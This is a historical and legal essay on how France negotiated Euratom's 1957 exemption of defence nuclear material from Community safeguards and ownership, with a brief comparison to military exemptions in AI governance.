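# Euratom's exemption for French nuclear weapons material and its bearing on military exemptions in AI governance

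## What Euratom is and why civil and military uses draw on the same material

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) is the organisation through which the member states of the European Union promote and supervise nuclear energy. Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany founded it by a treaty signed in Rome on 25 March 1957, which took effect on 1 January 1958. The United Kingdom left in January 2020, and France has since been the only member with nuclear weapons. Euratom's inspectors check civil nuclear material in all the member states, and the Community legally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium that they check. Material for defence is exempt from both inspection and Community ownership.

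### Tasks and institutions

Euratom's founders wanted nuclear power for electricity. In 1956 the Suez crisis disrupted Europe's oil supply, and the six governments asked three experts how far nuclear power could fill the gap. According to CVCE's *The failure of Euratom*, a short history from a research centre in Luxembourg, the experts expected energy imports to double or even triple within a few years. They recommended gradually replacing coal and oil power stations with nuclear ones.

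The text now in force, the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), gives the Community eight tasks. Six are typical of industrial policy: research, safety standards, investment, a regular supply of ores and fuels, a common market in nuclear equipment, and relations with other countries. The other two require the Community to ensure that nobody diverts nuclear material from its intended purposes, and to exercise a right of ownership over "special fissile materials", the treaty's term for plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium.

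Euratom's supervisory role had a commercial origin. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, explains in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) that the United States, the largest supplier of nuclear material in the 1950s, would export it only if it stayed in civilian use and remained traceable. Supervision also looked like a way to keep West Germany from building a bomb.

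Euratom is still a legal person separate from the EU, but it has had no executive of its own since 1967. The European Commission carries out most of its work, and the Commission's energy department runs the inspections. The Commission also writes the regulation that tells plant operators what to record and report, but the Council, where the member governments sit, has to approve it. The latest version came into force on 6 July 2025 (European Commission, 2025). The European Parliament can only give an opinion. The Court of Justice hears appeals against sanctions, and if someone blocks an inspection, the Court's president decides within three days whether to compel it.

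The Euratom Supply Agency (ESA) has an option on ores and nuclear materials produced in the member states, and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts, wherever the material comes from. The Commission appoints its director general and can veto its decisions. The *ESA Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes the agency's central role as security of supply, which it pursues through these legal powers, market analysis and contacts with industry.

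### Uranium, plutonium and the plants that make them

Nuclear power stations and nuclear weapons both get their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. Each split releases neutrons that can split further nuclei, and in a large enough quantity of suitable material this chain reaction sustains itself. A reactor keeps the reaction at a steady rate, whereas in a bomb it grows uncontrollably within about a millionth of a second.

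Natural uranium cannot fuel a bomb or most reactors, because only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical but differ in weight by about 1%, so most plants today turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges. The heavier atoms drift towards the wall, and operators draw off the gas that is slightly richer in uranium-235 and repeat the step in the next centrifuge. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 3 to 5%, while weapons typically contain uranium enriched to 90% or more, according to *Nuclear 101*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. By convention, uranium counts as "highly enriched" at 20% or more, because a weapon of practical size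 is not feasible below that level.

The step from fuel to bomb material is smaller than those percentages suggest. A tonne of natural uranium contains 7 kg of uranium-235 and 993 kg of uranium-238. Leaving losses aside, enriching it to 3.5% means removing about 800 kg of the uranium-238, and going from there to 90% means removing only about 190 kg more. NTI estimates that nearly 6,000 early-generation centrifuges could make about 40 kg of weapons-grade uranium in a year from natural uranium, or about 180 kg from uranium already at 3.5%. The same machines can make fuel or weapons material, and only legal prohibitions stop a country with an enrichment plant from continuing to weapons level.

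Enrichment level does not separate civil from military uranium either. Submarine reactors and some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium, according to *What is Uranium?* (2023) by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the worldwide nuclear inspectorate. The *Global Fissile Material Report 2022*, by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, gives the example of a research reactor in Israel that uses fuel enriched to 93%. The United States supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the IAEA inspects it.

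When a uranium-238 nucleus in a reactor absorbs a neutron, it turns within days into plutonium-239, which works very well in a bomb. If the fuel stays in the reactor, some of that plutonium absorbs more neutrons and becomes heavier isotopes, chiefly plutonium-240, which emits neutrons spontaneously and can start the chain reaction before the bomb has fully assembled. Operators therefore remove the fuel earlier when they want plutonium for weapons than when they want electricity. Weapon-grade plutonium is more than 90% plutonium-239, compared with 50 to 60% for the plutonium in typical spent power-reactor fuel.

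Power-reactor plutonium can be used in weapons despite this difference, although many people in the nuclear industry believed for a time that it could not. IPFM estimates that a Nagasaki-type bomb made with it would have a yield of at least about 1,000 tonnes of TNT, which would still be devastating. More modern designs are insensitive to the mix of isotopes.

A reprocessing plant must chemically separate the plutonium from spent fuel before anyone can use it for fuel or bombs. American scientists developed reprocessing during the Second World War to make a bomb, and the civilian applications came later (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium*, 2021). India shows how material can move between civil and military uses in both directions. IPFM estimates that the first fuel discharged from Indian power reactors may have contained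 slightly over 100 kg of weapon-grade plutonium, but whether any of it entered the weapons stockpile is uncertain. In the other direction, the first core of an Indian test reactor used about 50 kg of weapon-grade plutonium from that stockpile.

The IAEA assumes that a first-generation bomb takes 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. At the start of 2025 the world held about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium and 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium that had not yet been in a reactor, according to IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). IPFM counts material as unavailable for weapons if it comes from outside a weapons programme, or if an agreement or a national declaration rules out that use. The line between civil and military stocks therefore depends on the material's history and on commitments about its use, so a chemist could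 not tell from a sample which stock it belongs to.

### What safeguards check

Safeguards are the accounting and inspection by which an outside body checks whether holders use nuclear material as they declared. Inspectors cannot tell from the material itself what it is for, so they start from the holder's declaration. Operators describe their plant to the Commission, keep records, and report their receipts, shipments and stock. As in a stock audit, the opening stock plus receipts and production, minus shipments and consumption, should equal what inspectors find, and the operator has to explain any gap. Euratom's inspectors have a right of access at all times to the places, data and people they need. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision approving a Commission Regulation (Euratom)* (2023) describes the system as an exclusive competence of the Community, which means that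 national governments have given up their own authority over it.

Article 77 of the treaty requires the Commission to satisfy itself that materials are "not diverted from their intended uses as declared by the users", but it does not require the declared use to be peaceful. A second clause partly fills this gap by requiring the Commission to enforce conditions that the Community has accepted from outside suppliers, such as a peaceful-use obligation, which bars military use of the supplied material and anything produced from it. Mildenstein describes civilian use as the system's primary goal, but she also concludes that the treaty is not a classical non-proliferation instrument, which fits the text better. Citing a 1997 study, she adds that Euratom does not routinely use techniques for finding undeclared activity, such as sampling the environment for traces of radioactivity. Its inspectors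 are better placed to detect accounting errors or theft at a known plant than to find an undeclared one.

The IAEA also applies safeguards, and in most EU countries Euratom and IAEA inspectors visit the same plants and co-ordinate their work. Their mandates differ, largely because the IAEA's main task comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. That treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and requires the other parties to accept inspection.

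| | Euratom | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | EU member states | Worldwide |
| What inspectors ask | Do holders use material as they declared? | Has a state turned peaceful material into weapons? |
| Legal form | Law that binds plant operators directly | Agreements with states |
| Nuclear-weapon states | Same rules as other members, except for defence material | Only what the state volunteers |
| First stage covered | Uranium ore | Uranium after further processing |
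| Disputes | Court of Justice | Arbitration, so far unused |

The Commission supervises all civil material in France, while the IAEA inspects only certain civil installations, under an agreement that France entered voluntarily. Euratom is therefore the only outside inspector for most French civil material.

### Ownership and the missing material

An owner could in principle do much more than an inspector, who reports that material is missing or in the wrong place. An owner could decide who receives the material, what they may do with it, where the surplus is stored and whether any of it leaves the country, and could take it back from a holder who broke the terms. The treaty contains a version of most of these powers. Producers must offer their output to the Supply Agency, which may sell it on, store it or, with the Commission's permission, export it. The Commission may require plants to deposit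 surplus material in stores that it can supervise, and its heaviest sanction is to withdraw material. But the treaty also gives lawful holders an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to safeguards and the other treaty rules. They can reclaim deposited material on request, and any gain or loss in its value is theirs. Mildenstein calls the ownership nominal, and her list of sanctions supports this. In the eight cases she lists between 1990 and 2006, the Commission issued seven warnings and placed one German fuel company under outside administration, but never took any material away.

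The six governments created an organisation to own and inspect fissile material but, after hard bargaining by France, exempted the most dangerous material, which goes into bombs. Under this defence exemption, safeguards stop once a state has begun specially processing material for defence use. The Community owns only the material its safeguards cover, so its ownership ends at the same point.

The exemption for French defence material seems less odd if the treaty is primarily an economic instrument, as Mildenstein argues. American suppliers wanted to know what happened to their own exports, and the exemption need not have troubled them as long as it didn't cover their uranium. There is still a practical difficulty. If the same centrifuges and reprocessing lines can serve a power station or an arsenal, someone has to specify when a given kilogram moves between civil and military use, and inspectors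 have to vouch for the civil side without seeing the military one.

People who design institutions for AI care about this case because hospitals and armies can use the same chips and models, so they too must decide whether a civilian regulator should have authority over military uses. Euratom's members chose a military exemption and have worked under it since 1958.

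## How France won the exemption in the negotiations of 1955 to 1957

Early in 1955 Jean Monnet, the French official who headed the European Coal and Steel Community, wanted a second community for atomic energy that would be wholly peaceful and treat all its members alike. Two years later six governments signed the Euratom treaty, which let Euratom inspect all of West Germany's nuclear industry but only the civil part of France's. The French negotiators won this exemption because they never dropped the demand and because the governments that objected cared more about other goals.

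In August 1954 the French National Assembly rejected the European Defence Community, a plan for a joint European army, partly because influential people in France thought it would bar the country from nuclear weapons. The allies then rearmed West Germany through NATO and the Western European Union instead. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer declared that West Germany would make no atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, but France made no such promise. According to Gunnar Skogmar's *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957* (1999), which draws heavily on American diplomatic records, the French government authorised secret studies of a nuclear weapon at the end of 1954 and set aside secret funds in May 1955. France and West Germany therefore began the Euratom talks with different military rights. All the negotiators also knew that the French Assembly could reject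 a European treaty.

### What the parties wanted

Monnet left the Coal and Steel Community and assembled the Action Committee for the United States of Europe, a group of party and trade-union leaders from the six countries. On 18 January 1956 it adopted a *Joint declaration to be submitted for Parliamentary approval* (1956), which called for an "exclusively peaceful development of atomic energy". The committee wanted Euratom to be the sole buyer of nuclear fuel, to own it and to control its use. No member would then have had its own fuel for a national bomb. Monnet thought American nuclear protection was enough for Europe.

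Euratom had support in France from both opponents and supporters of a French bomb. The opponents liked Monnet's model. The weapons lobby, which was strong among the Gaullists and in the state's atomic energy commission, hoped that France's neighbours would pay for part of the civil programme so that France could spend more of its own money on the military one. Étienne Deschamps's *Euratom and France's military plans* describes this camp as willing to accept Euratom only if it had no supervision over French weapons research. The lobby most wanted a shared enrichment plant, which it thought France could not afford alone. Britain had turned down a French request for enrichment technology in February 1955, after the Americans objected.

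Guy Mollet, the Socialist leader who became prime minister at the end of January 1956, belonged to Monnet's committee. But he headed a minority government that included a Gaullist minister, and he mainly wanted parliament to approve treaties that would tie West Germany to its western neighbours.

The German government wanted equal treatment, though its members disagreed about why. Its negotiators argued that safeguards could be effective only if Euratom inspected both military and civil plants. They feared that France would use the inspectors to learn about German technology while keeping its own knowledge secret by calling it military. Ludwig Erhard, the economics minister, regarded a fuel monopoly as French state planning. Franz Josef Strauss, the minister for atomic energy, wanted a free market in fuel and co-operation with the Americans and British, and admitted in private that he also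 wanted to keep a German weapon possible. The Social Democrats, in opposition, wanted to rule out weapons for both countries. Adenauer cared less about the details than about tying West Germany to the West, and in January 1956 he ordered his ministers not to let the talks fail.

The United States took no part in the negotiations, but it could offer more enriched uranium, technology and money than any country that did. Besides keeping track of American exports, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wanted to bind West Germany to its neighbours so tightly that it would never drift towards neutrality or the Soviet Union. He also wanted one strong inspectorate instead of many national programmes that could turn to weapons, and he disliked the idea of a French bomb. In February 1956 he suggested to two French representatives that countries without atomic weapons might agree not to make any for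 about five years, while the existing nuclear powers tried to negotiate theirs away.

American diplomats did not press this in public. The ambassador in Paris, Douglas Dillon, warned that if the French came to believe Washington wanted them to renounce the bomb, the protest would defeat any such treaty. Monnet gave the same advice. A few days before the six foreign ministers met in Venice in May 1956, Dulles instructed American embassies to leave the weapons question to the Europeans. But he said that Euratom had to have authority over fuel "as complete as if Euratom owned fuel", and that without it the United States might not be able to co-operate much. Skogmar points out that this was the only condition the Americans set. They did not use their considerable leverage to press for equality between France and Germany, and the final treaty is likewise stronger on ownership than on equality.

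### Spaak's moratorium and the French version of it

The six foreign ministers launched the talks at Messina in June 1955, and Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, then led the committee of experts. In his memoirs, *Combats inachevés* (1969), Spaak recalls that the French foreign minister, Antoine Pinay, told him privately that autumn that the French parliament would never pass a treaty that stood in the way of France's military development. Félix Gaillard, who led the French delegation, told him the same. Spaak took the warnings seriously and looked for a compromise, against his own convictions.

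His committee at first avoided the problem. An early draft on atomic energy did not mention military uses, so as not to stir up opinion in the six countries. The delegates also cut the subject from the committee's final report, the Spaak Report of April 1956, just before publication. Meanwhile Michel Debré, a Gaullist politician, accused Spaak in the newspaper *Combat* of digging France's grave.

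On 24 April 1956 Spaak wrote to the other foreign ministers with his own proposal. Members would give up making strategic nuclear weapons for a fixed period, unless circumstances changed and the ministers unanimously decided otherwise. After that period, a member could make such weapons only if at least two others agreed. Euratom would supply the fuel, and its inspectors would apply the same rules as for civil uses.

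Later accounts differ on the proposal's date and terms. Deschamps dates it to May 1955, which cannot be right, because the Messina conference had not yet met and Spaak had no committee to chair. The French defence minister was still arguing over the proposal in June 1956, which fits Spaak's date. Skogmar summarises the terms as no bomb test for five years, followed by a vote in Euratom. The letter as Spaak reprints it gives no number of years and bans manufacture rather than testing. The difference matters because the French government accepted a pause only after replacing the ban on manufacture with one on explosions.

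The defence minister, Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, opposed even a pause. In March 1956 he had been willing to consider a conditional one until the end of 1958, covering manufacture but not research. By June he had changed his mind, and he explained why to the new foreign minister in the *Note from Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury to Christian Pineau* (1956). He thought a temporary renunciation would probably become permanent. During the pause France would get its enriched uranium either from the United States, which attached strict conditions, or from a joint European plant restricted to peaceful purposes. When the pause ended, France would have no uranium it could legally use in a bomb, and it would have lost years it could have spent building its own plant. He asked for a right to make weapons at any time, with any fuel, including fuel from the Supply Agency. If the partners refused France the output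 of joint plants, he said, it had to remain free to set up its own production line.

The argument was a good one, because a country whose uranium all comes with peaceful-use obligations can have a legal right to build weapons but no uranium it may use for them. Bourgès-Maunoury saw that the terms on which France obtained its uranium would matter as much as the wording of the moratorium.

Mollet's government put Euratom to the National Assembly in early July 1956, before there was a treaty to ratify. It wanted a mandate to negotiate, and it wanted to settle the weapons question before opponents could build a campaign around it. Bourgès-Maunoury's statement, which an army journal reprinted as *Position de Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury sur l'utilisation militaire de l'énergie nucléaire* (1956), shows how far the government had moved from Spaak's terms:

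| | Spaak's letter, April 1956 | French ministers, July 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Making strategic nuclear weapons | Exploding a bomb, but not preparing to |
| For how long | A fixed period, length left open | Four years |
| Afterwards | Manufacture needs the consent of two other members | France regains its freedom after "simple consultation" |
| Fuel for weapons | From Euratom, with no special allocation in a shortage unless ministers agree unanimously | France may use directly what it produces itself |

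On these terms the pause would hardly delay the French weapons programme, since a bomb would not be ready much sooner in any case. Bourgès-Maunoury told the deputies that plutonium output set the programme's pace, and that France would not lose a minute if it used the four years to build up production and prepare the tests. In October he told Mollet privately that the first test should take place in late 1959 or early 1960, and urged him not to commit himself on the date unless he had to. He presumably saw the risk that the partners would count the four years from the start of the treaty, which would have pushed the test back to 1962.

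The Assembly voted 332 to 181 to continue the negotiations. The vote was a defeat for Monnet's plan for a purely peaceful Euratom. Afterwards, Mollet could tell his partners that parliament had approved the project on the understanding that France kept its right to build the bomb.

### The link to the Common Market and the deal of November 1956

The six governments were also negotiating a treaty for the Common Market, a customs union that became the European Economic Community. French industry and most French politicians feared the Common Market, while German industry was hostile to Euratom. Adenauer told his cabinet in February 1956 that the two treaties had to go together. He suspected that once the French had Euratom, they would reject the Common Market for good.

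Mollet's ministers preferred to get Euratom through first and use that success to win over French opinion. His foreign minister, Christian Pineau, later called Euratom "the smokescreen behind which the Common Market had hidden itself", as the historian Wilfried Loth quotes in *60 Years ago*. Dulles also opposed the link, because he thought the Common Market would take years and might cause Euratom to fail with it. But the Germans prevailed, and at Venice in May 1956 Pineau agreed to negotiate both treaties.

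At the same meeting the Germans demanded that inspectors treat military uses exactly like peaceful ones. The French proposed Spaak's compromise as the starting point for further discussion, and the ministers postponed the question. By October the French delegation was proposing to set military uses aside entirely while the treaty was drafted. In *Lettre de Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury à Guy Mollet* (1956), dated 10 October, Bourgès-Maunoury warned that this was dangerous because military uses affected almost every chapter, including fuel supply, patents, inspection and health protection. If the negotiators finished the civil clauses first, they would have to reopen everything they had agreed when they came back to the military ones. He wanted general clauses that did not hinder weapons work, or explicit exceptions where they did.

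He was more flexible on inspection than his June note suggests. He wrote that France would declare how much fissile material it put to military use and any depleted material it returned to the civil economy. It would not accept control over the transformation and processing of the material, because inspectors might learn how it made its bombs. The final treaty's cut-off, the start of special processing for defence, is close to the limit he set in this letter.

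The foreign ministers met again in Paris on 20 and 21 October and failed to agree. The immediate dispute was about the Common Market. France wanted its partners to move towards its 40-hour working week so that its industry would not be at a disadvantage, and the Germans refused. Their refusal reflected a broader reluctance to give France a special position as a nuclear and colonial power. Erhard wanted to abandon the talks and take up a British proposal for a wider free-trade area.

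Adenauer overruled him and went to Paris on 6 November. British and French troops were then fighting in Egypt to reverse the nationalisation of the Suez Canal, and the United States and the Soviet Union were pressing them to stop. Mollet learned during the visit that Britain had given in. According to Pineau, Adenauer responded, "And now we must create Europe!" The two leaders then approved the compromise their officials had prepared, without further discussion.

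On the Common Market, Germany accepted that French industries could claim protection if working hours did not converge. On Euratom, Germany dropped its demand for free trade in nuclear fuel and accepted that the Community would have first claim on nuclear material and supply it centrally. In return, France agreed that members could buy directly from outside if the Community's supply agency could not deliver or charged abusive prices, and that the agency's monopoly would lapse after a period unless the ministers renewed it. Mollet also promised to work to complete both treaties at the same time.

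Germany's gains on fuel were modest. When ministry officials reviewed the deal in Bonn on 10 November, the atomic ministry's representative called it an illusion to think that a Euratom body would ever find the prices of Euratom's own agency abusive.

Historians disagree about whether the two leaders also settled defence inspection that day. Loth writes that Adenauer conceded in principle that Euratom would have no control functions in the military field. Skogmar writes that Adenauer accepted research that would allow a French explosion in four years and weakened the German demand for inspection of everything, but that full exemption of the defence sector came later. Deschamps dates the concession to January 1957. The German foreign ministry's papers support the later date. Its summary of 8 November, the *Aufzeichnung des Auswärtigen Amts über das Treffen Mollet-Adenauer in Paris* (1956),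 covers only fuel supply under the heading of Euratom. A longer memorandum of 12 November, the *Vermerk des Auswärtigen Amts der BRD über das Treffen Mollet-Adenauer in Paris* (1956), states that supply was the only Euratom question discussed and lists military patents as completely unresolved.

These papers do not rule out a private understanding. Officials wrote the first one to brief a parliamentary committee, and neither leader had much reason to publicize a concession that the German cabinet would dislike. Most likely, Adenauer let Mollet know in November that he would not wreck the treaties over French weapons, and the formal exemption followed in January. *Usages militaires éventuels de l'énergie atomique* (1957), a note from the Brussels negotiations, reported on 1 February that the military question had become much less urgent and that nobody now thought of asking France for a permanent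 renunciation. France was apparently still willing to forgo explosions for some years, but not preparatory experiments. Spaak records that the governments never adopted his proposal.

Historians also dispute how much Suez contributed. The French historian Pierre Guillen held that the crisis led Mollet to accept the two treaties together. Loth disagrees, because Maurice Faure, the head of the French delegation, had already accepted a simultaneous signature in a negotiating session on 26 July 1956, before the crisis came to a head. The government still regarded postponing the Common Market as a way out if the terms were bad, so Mollet's promise in November was a concession to Adenauer, though a smaller one than if France had resisted linking the treaties until then. Suez made Mollet's cabinet readier to compromise on Europe and, according to Deschamps, also convinced France that it needed nuclear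 weapons as soon as possible.

### Ownership and the enrichment plant

The last big dispute was over who would own the fuel. The Spaak Report had proposed leasing because the Germans would not accept permanent Community ownership. France pressed for Community ownership, even though it was seeking to keep its own weapons material out of the Community's hands.

A week after the Paris meeting, Mollet wrote to Adenauer to explain why. The text survives in a *Telegram from Maurice Faure to Maurice Couve de Murville* (1956), which the head of the French delegation sent to the ambassador in Bonn. Mollet argued that Europe would need large quantities of American fissile material and that someone would have to control its use. If Euratom did not, either the Americans or a United Nations agency with Soviet, Arab and Asian members would. The Americans would hand the task to Euratom only if it had the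 same rights over the material as their own government had at home, which meant exclusive ownership. In October the foreign ministers had agreed on vaguer rights "sui generis" (of their own kind), which Mollet considered insufficient. He offered to limit ownership to a fixed term and to let users own ores and unenriched material.

Mollet slightly overstated the American position. When Spaak asked Dulles in February 1957 whether the draft treaty would cause problems, Dulles did not insist that it provide for common ownership, but said that "we would certainly be happier if it did so". Monnet nevertheless persuaded Adenauer that American support depended on common ownership, and Adenauer gave way when the heads of government met in Paris on 19 and 20 February. In exchange, he got two limits. Community ownership would cover only special fissile materials, and lawful holders would have an unlimited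 right to use and consume them. This trade produced the "nominal" ownership that Mildenstein describes. The Community held legal title, as the Americans and the French had asked, but German companies kept nearly all the practical benefits of ownership.

Community ownership did not restrict the French weapons programme, because it covered only material subject to safeguards. The Americans eventually trusted Euratom as Mollet had hoped. In the 1958 co-operation agreement they let it inspect the material they supplied, which Skogmar describes as the only time the United States accepted self-inspection of its nuclear exports.

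France failed to get its enrichment plant. Pinay had proposed a Franco-German one to Adenauer in April 1955 and received an evasive answer. The Americans briefly considered helping. A State Department memorandum of December 1955 suggested that the United States provide the know-how and some of the money for a jointly owned European plant, perhaps in the Saar, for peaceful use only. The aim was to bring the most sensitive technology under common control before any country built it alone. Gerard Smith, Dulles's adviser on atomic energy, objected that the plant would end the American monopoly on selling enriched uranium, and the US Atomic Energy Commission refused to share the technology. One of its members said that keeping France out of enrichment was the way to slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

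President Eisenhower announced in February 1956 that the United States would make 20,000 kg of uranium-235 available for civilian reactors abroad. In November the Atomic Energy Commission published prices so low that some Europeans suspected dumping. A European enrichment plant now looked like a waste of money to everyone except the French, who wanted uranium without conditions attached. The Germans had a further reason to refuse, since they would have been paying for a plant that helped to arm France while they remained bound by Adenauer's declaration of 1954. A committee of three experts, which Mollet and Adenauer had endorsed in November, advised firmly against building the plant for the time being. France decided to build one alone, at great expense.

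By refusing to help with a shared plant, the United States made French enrichment slower and more expensive, but it also lost the chance to have the plant under Euratom's control from the start. France built a national plant instead and could use its output for weapons.

### Whether equal treatment would have sunk the treaty

Skogmar concludes that if the United States had made equality a condition of its co-operation, France would most probably not have ratified Euratom, and perhaps not the Common Market either. Equality could have meant that France renounced weapons as Germany had, or that it kept the right to make them but let Euratom inspect the work. The evidence that France would have refused is much stronger for renunciation than for inspection.

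Almost everyone who knew the French parliament thought it would reject a permanent renunciation of nuclear weapons. Pinay and Gaillard told Spaak so, although negotiators have an interest in claiming that their parliament leaves them no choice. René Mayer is a better witness. He had succeeded Monnet as head of the Coal and Steel Community, and Debré attacked them both, so he had little reason to exaggerate on behalf of the bomb. He told Dulles in February 1956 that France would never permanently give up atomic weapons if other countries had them. Dillon rated the chances of a renunciation as "extremely slight". Monnet was more hopeful, provided the Americans stayed out of the argument. They did, but the July debate still went against him.

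The final vote also suggests that France needed the exemption to ratify Euratom. In July 1957 the Assembly approved the two treaties, with the exemption in place, by 342 to 239. They would have failed if 52 deputies had changed sides, so a treaty that drove away the Gaullists' sympathisers in other parties could have been defeated. The deputies were also voting on the Common Market, however, so the result doesn't reflect only their views on the bomb.

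It is harder to judge whether France would also have rejected inspection of its weapons material, because that depends on how much the inspectors would have seen. Bourgès-Maunoury, the minister most committed to the bomb, was prepared to declare the quantities that went to military use. A treaty could have required France to report those totals regularly and let Euratom check them where material left the civil sector, while keeping inspectors out of weapons plants. That would have fallen well short of equality, but it would have given the partners a firmer idea of where the civil sector ended. There is no sign that the Germans pushed for such a compromise. They asked for inspection of everything, then gave this up in return for progress on both treaties. After Suez, Mollet needed an agreement about as badly as Adenauer did, so Adenauer may have had more room to bargain than he used.

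The United States had its own reason not to regret the result. West Germany could also have gained equality with France by sharing in the bomb. In 1957 and 1958 France, West Germany and Italy discussed developing nuclear weapons jointly, until Charles de Gaulle returned to power and ended the talks. Skogmar argues that France's decision to develop nuclear weapons alone made a joint European arsenal less likely, and the Americans wanted a joint arsenal even less than a French one.

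France therefore probably would not have ratified the treaty without some exemption, but nobody tested whether it would have accepted a narrower one. The parties later disagreed about the terms of the bargain. Spaak understood it as a degree of military freedom in return for certain controls, and by 1969 he was complaining that France had taken the freedom and refused the controls.

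## How the treaty takes defence material out of safeguards and ownership

The compromise of early 1957 takes up only a few lines of the Euratom treaty. One sentence in Article 84 exempts certain defence material from inspection, and Article 86 limits Community ownership to material that inspectors may check. Neither article mentions France or nuclear weapons. Both build on Article 77, which sets out what the inspectors are supposed to establish.

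### What counts as diversion

Under Article 77 in the European Union's consolidated text, material is diverted only if its holder uses it for a purpose other than the one declared. A company diverts plutonium if it declares it as reactor fuel and sends it to a weapons laboratory, but a state can declare plutonium for weapons and make weapons with it without diverting it. On a literal reading, a state would even be diverting plutonium if it declared it for weapons and then burned it in a power station.

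Other parts of the treaty are just as neutral about purpose. Of the eight tasks that the European Union text gives the Community, only the last, on relations with other countries, mentions peaceful uses. Article 52 forbids the Supply Agency to discriminate between users based on their intended use of the material, unless that use is unlawful or breaks a condition set by an outside supplier. A lawful weapons programme would thus have the same claim as an electricity company to uranium supplied without conditions. Bourgès-Maunoury had asked for roughly this in June 1956.

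Under the second clause of Article 77, the only bans on military use that the Commission enforces are the peaceful-use obligations that supplier countries impose. Mildenstein, in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin, lists nine countries with which Euratom now has co-operation agreements, including Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan and the United States. Two identical batches of enriched uranium in the same French store can therefore be under different legal restrictions on military use, depending on where each came from.

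### The conditions in Article 84

Article 84 begins by barring the Commission from treating material differently because of its intended use when applying safeguards. Under that rule alone, inspectors could follow plutonium into a warhead, but the article's last paragraph exempts some material "intended to meet defence requirements".

Material intended for defence is exempt from safeguards only while it is being "specially" processed for that purpose, or once that processing is complete and it is "placed or stored in a military establishment" in accordance with an operational plan. Plutonium that a defence ministry has reserved but not begun to process meets neither condition, so it stays under the same inspection as plutonium for a power station. The rule against discrimination prevents the Commission from singling out military customers for stricter checks, and also prevents operators from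 turning inspectors away merely because the army has ordered the material.

"Defence requirements" covers more than weapons. Mildenstein reads the exemption as covering military purposes in general, which would include fuel for a submarine reactor. The paragraph exempts materials and does not mention buildings or equipment, but the Court of Justice later excluded military installations as well, in a 2005 judgment summarised in InforMEA, a database of environmental law.

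A middle paragraph of Article 84 limits the inspectors' powers to the purposes of the safeguards chapter. This limit also applies to civil plants, and it partly addresses the German fear in 1956 that France would use Euratom inspections to learn about German technology.

### How ownership follows safeguards

Article 86 begins, in the European Union text, "Special fissile materials shall be the property of the Community." Alone, that sentence would make the Community the owner of France's warhead plutonium. The next sentence prevents this by limiting the Community's ownership to materials that a state, person or company produces or imports and that "are subject to the safeguards" of the treaty.

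The Community therefore owns material only if it is special fissile material and subject to safeguards. It does not own natural uranium in a civil plant, which inspectors check but which is not special fissile material. Nor does it own plutonium in a warhead, which is exempt from safeguards. Under Article 91, national law determines who owns everything that does not belong to the Community, so French property law governs the ownership of plutonium once it enters the weapons programme. The treaty requires no sale, transfer document or consent from the Community, and the Community receives no payment.

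One might expect an owner to notice the loss of a valuable asset, but the treaty's accounting rules ensure that the Community's title has no monetary value. The Supply Agency keeps a "Special Fissile Materials Financial Account" in the Community's name. Suppose a power company imports enriched uranium worth €1 million:

- Because the uranium becomes Community property, the agency credits the company with €1 million and debits the Community.
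- Because the uranium stays with the company, the agency debits the company €1 million and credits the Community.

The two entries cancel, so neither side owes the other anything. If the price later falls to €600,000, the company bears the loss, because Article 89 requires accounts that leave the Community with no gain or loss. The chapter has no separate entry for material that leaves Community ownership for defence use, and none seems necessary, since the Community had no money at stake.

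Article 87 gives away most of what remains of the Community's ownership by granting holders an unlimited right of use and consumption. Non-owners do not usually have the right to consume what they hold, but a reactor operator may legally use up the Community's uranium. Article 87 does not limit this right to peaceful purposes.

### What the Court made of the title

The European Court of Justice, in *Nolēmums 1/78* (1978), known in English as Ruling 1/78, gave the ownership more substance than these articles do. If the articles were the only evidence, Mildenstein's description of the ownership as nominal would be hard to dispute.

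The IAEA was then preparing a convention on protecting civil nuclear material against theft and sabotage. In June 1978 Belgium asked the Court whether member states could join it without the Community. In November the Court answered that they could join only if the Community also became a party for matters within its powers. The Court relied on the Community's powers over supply and safeguards. It also relied on the Community's ownership of fissile material, which the Commission and the Council had almost ignored in their earlier discussions.

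The judges held that the Community keeps the essential content of ownership however holders use the material, and that the final right to dispose of the material belongs to the Community. They declined to draw an exact line between the Community's title and the holders' right of use. In their view, the treaty's drafters gave the title to a single public body so that it could protect the general interest, including against dangers that nobody had foreseen. The negotiators of the 1950s had given little thought to theft and sabotage, for example, and the Community, as owner, was the proper body to respond to them.

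The Court also took a broad view of safeguards, concluding that they could include physical protection and that theft was also a form of diversion. It rejected the narrower interpretation, under which inspectors only compare actual uses with declared ones and others are responsible for preventing theft. The judges relied partly on the name of the safeguards chapter, reasoning that a check on safety could include physical protection. The early English translation in CVCE's *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (1957) calls the chapter "Safety Control", which conveys their point better than the later term "safeguards".

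The ruling's practical effect was modest. Tony Benn, the British energy secretary, told parliament in January 1979 that the Community would have to be associated with the new convention, according to Hansard (1979), the official record of debates. But nobody had suggested amending the regulation that governed inspections. The ruling strengthened the Community's position relative to the governments, which could no longer make commitments about the Community's material without its involvement. Plant operators could go on using and consuming the material as before.

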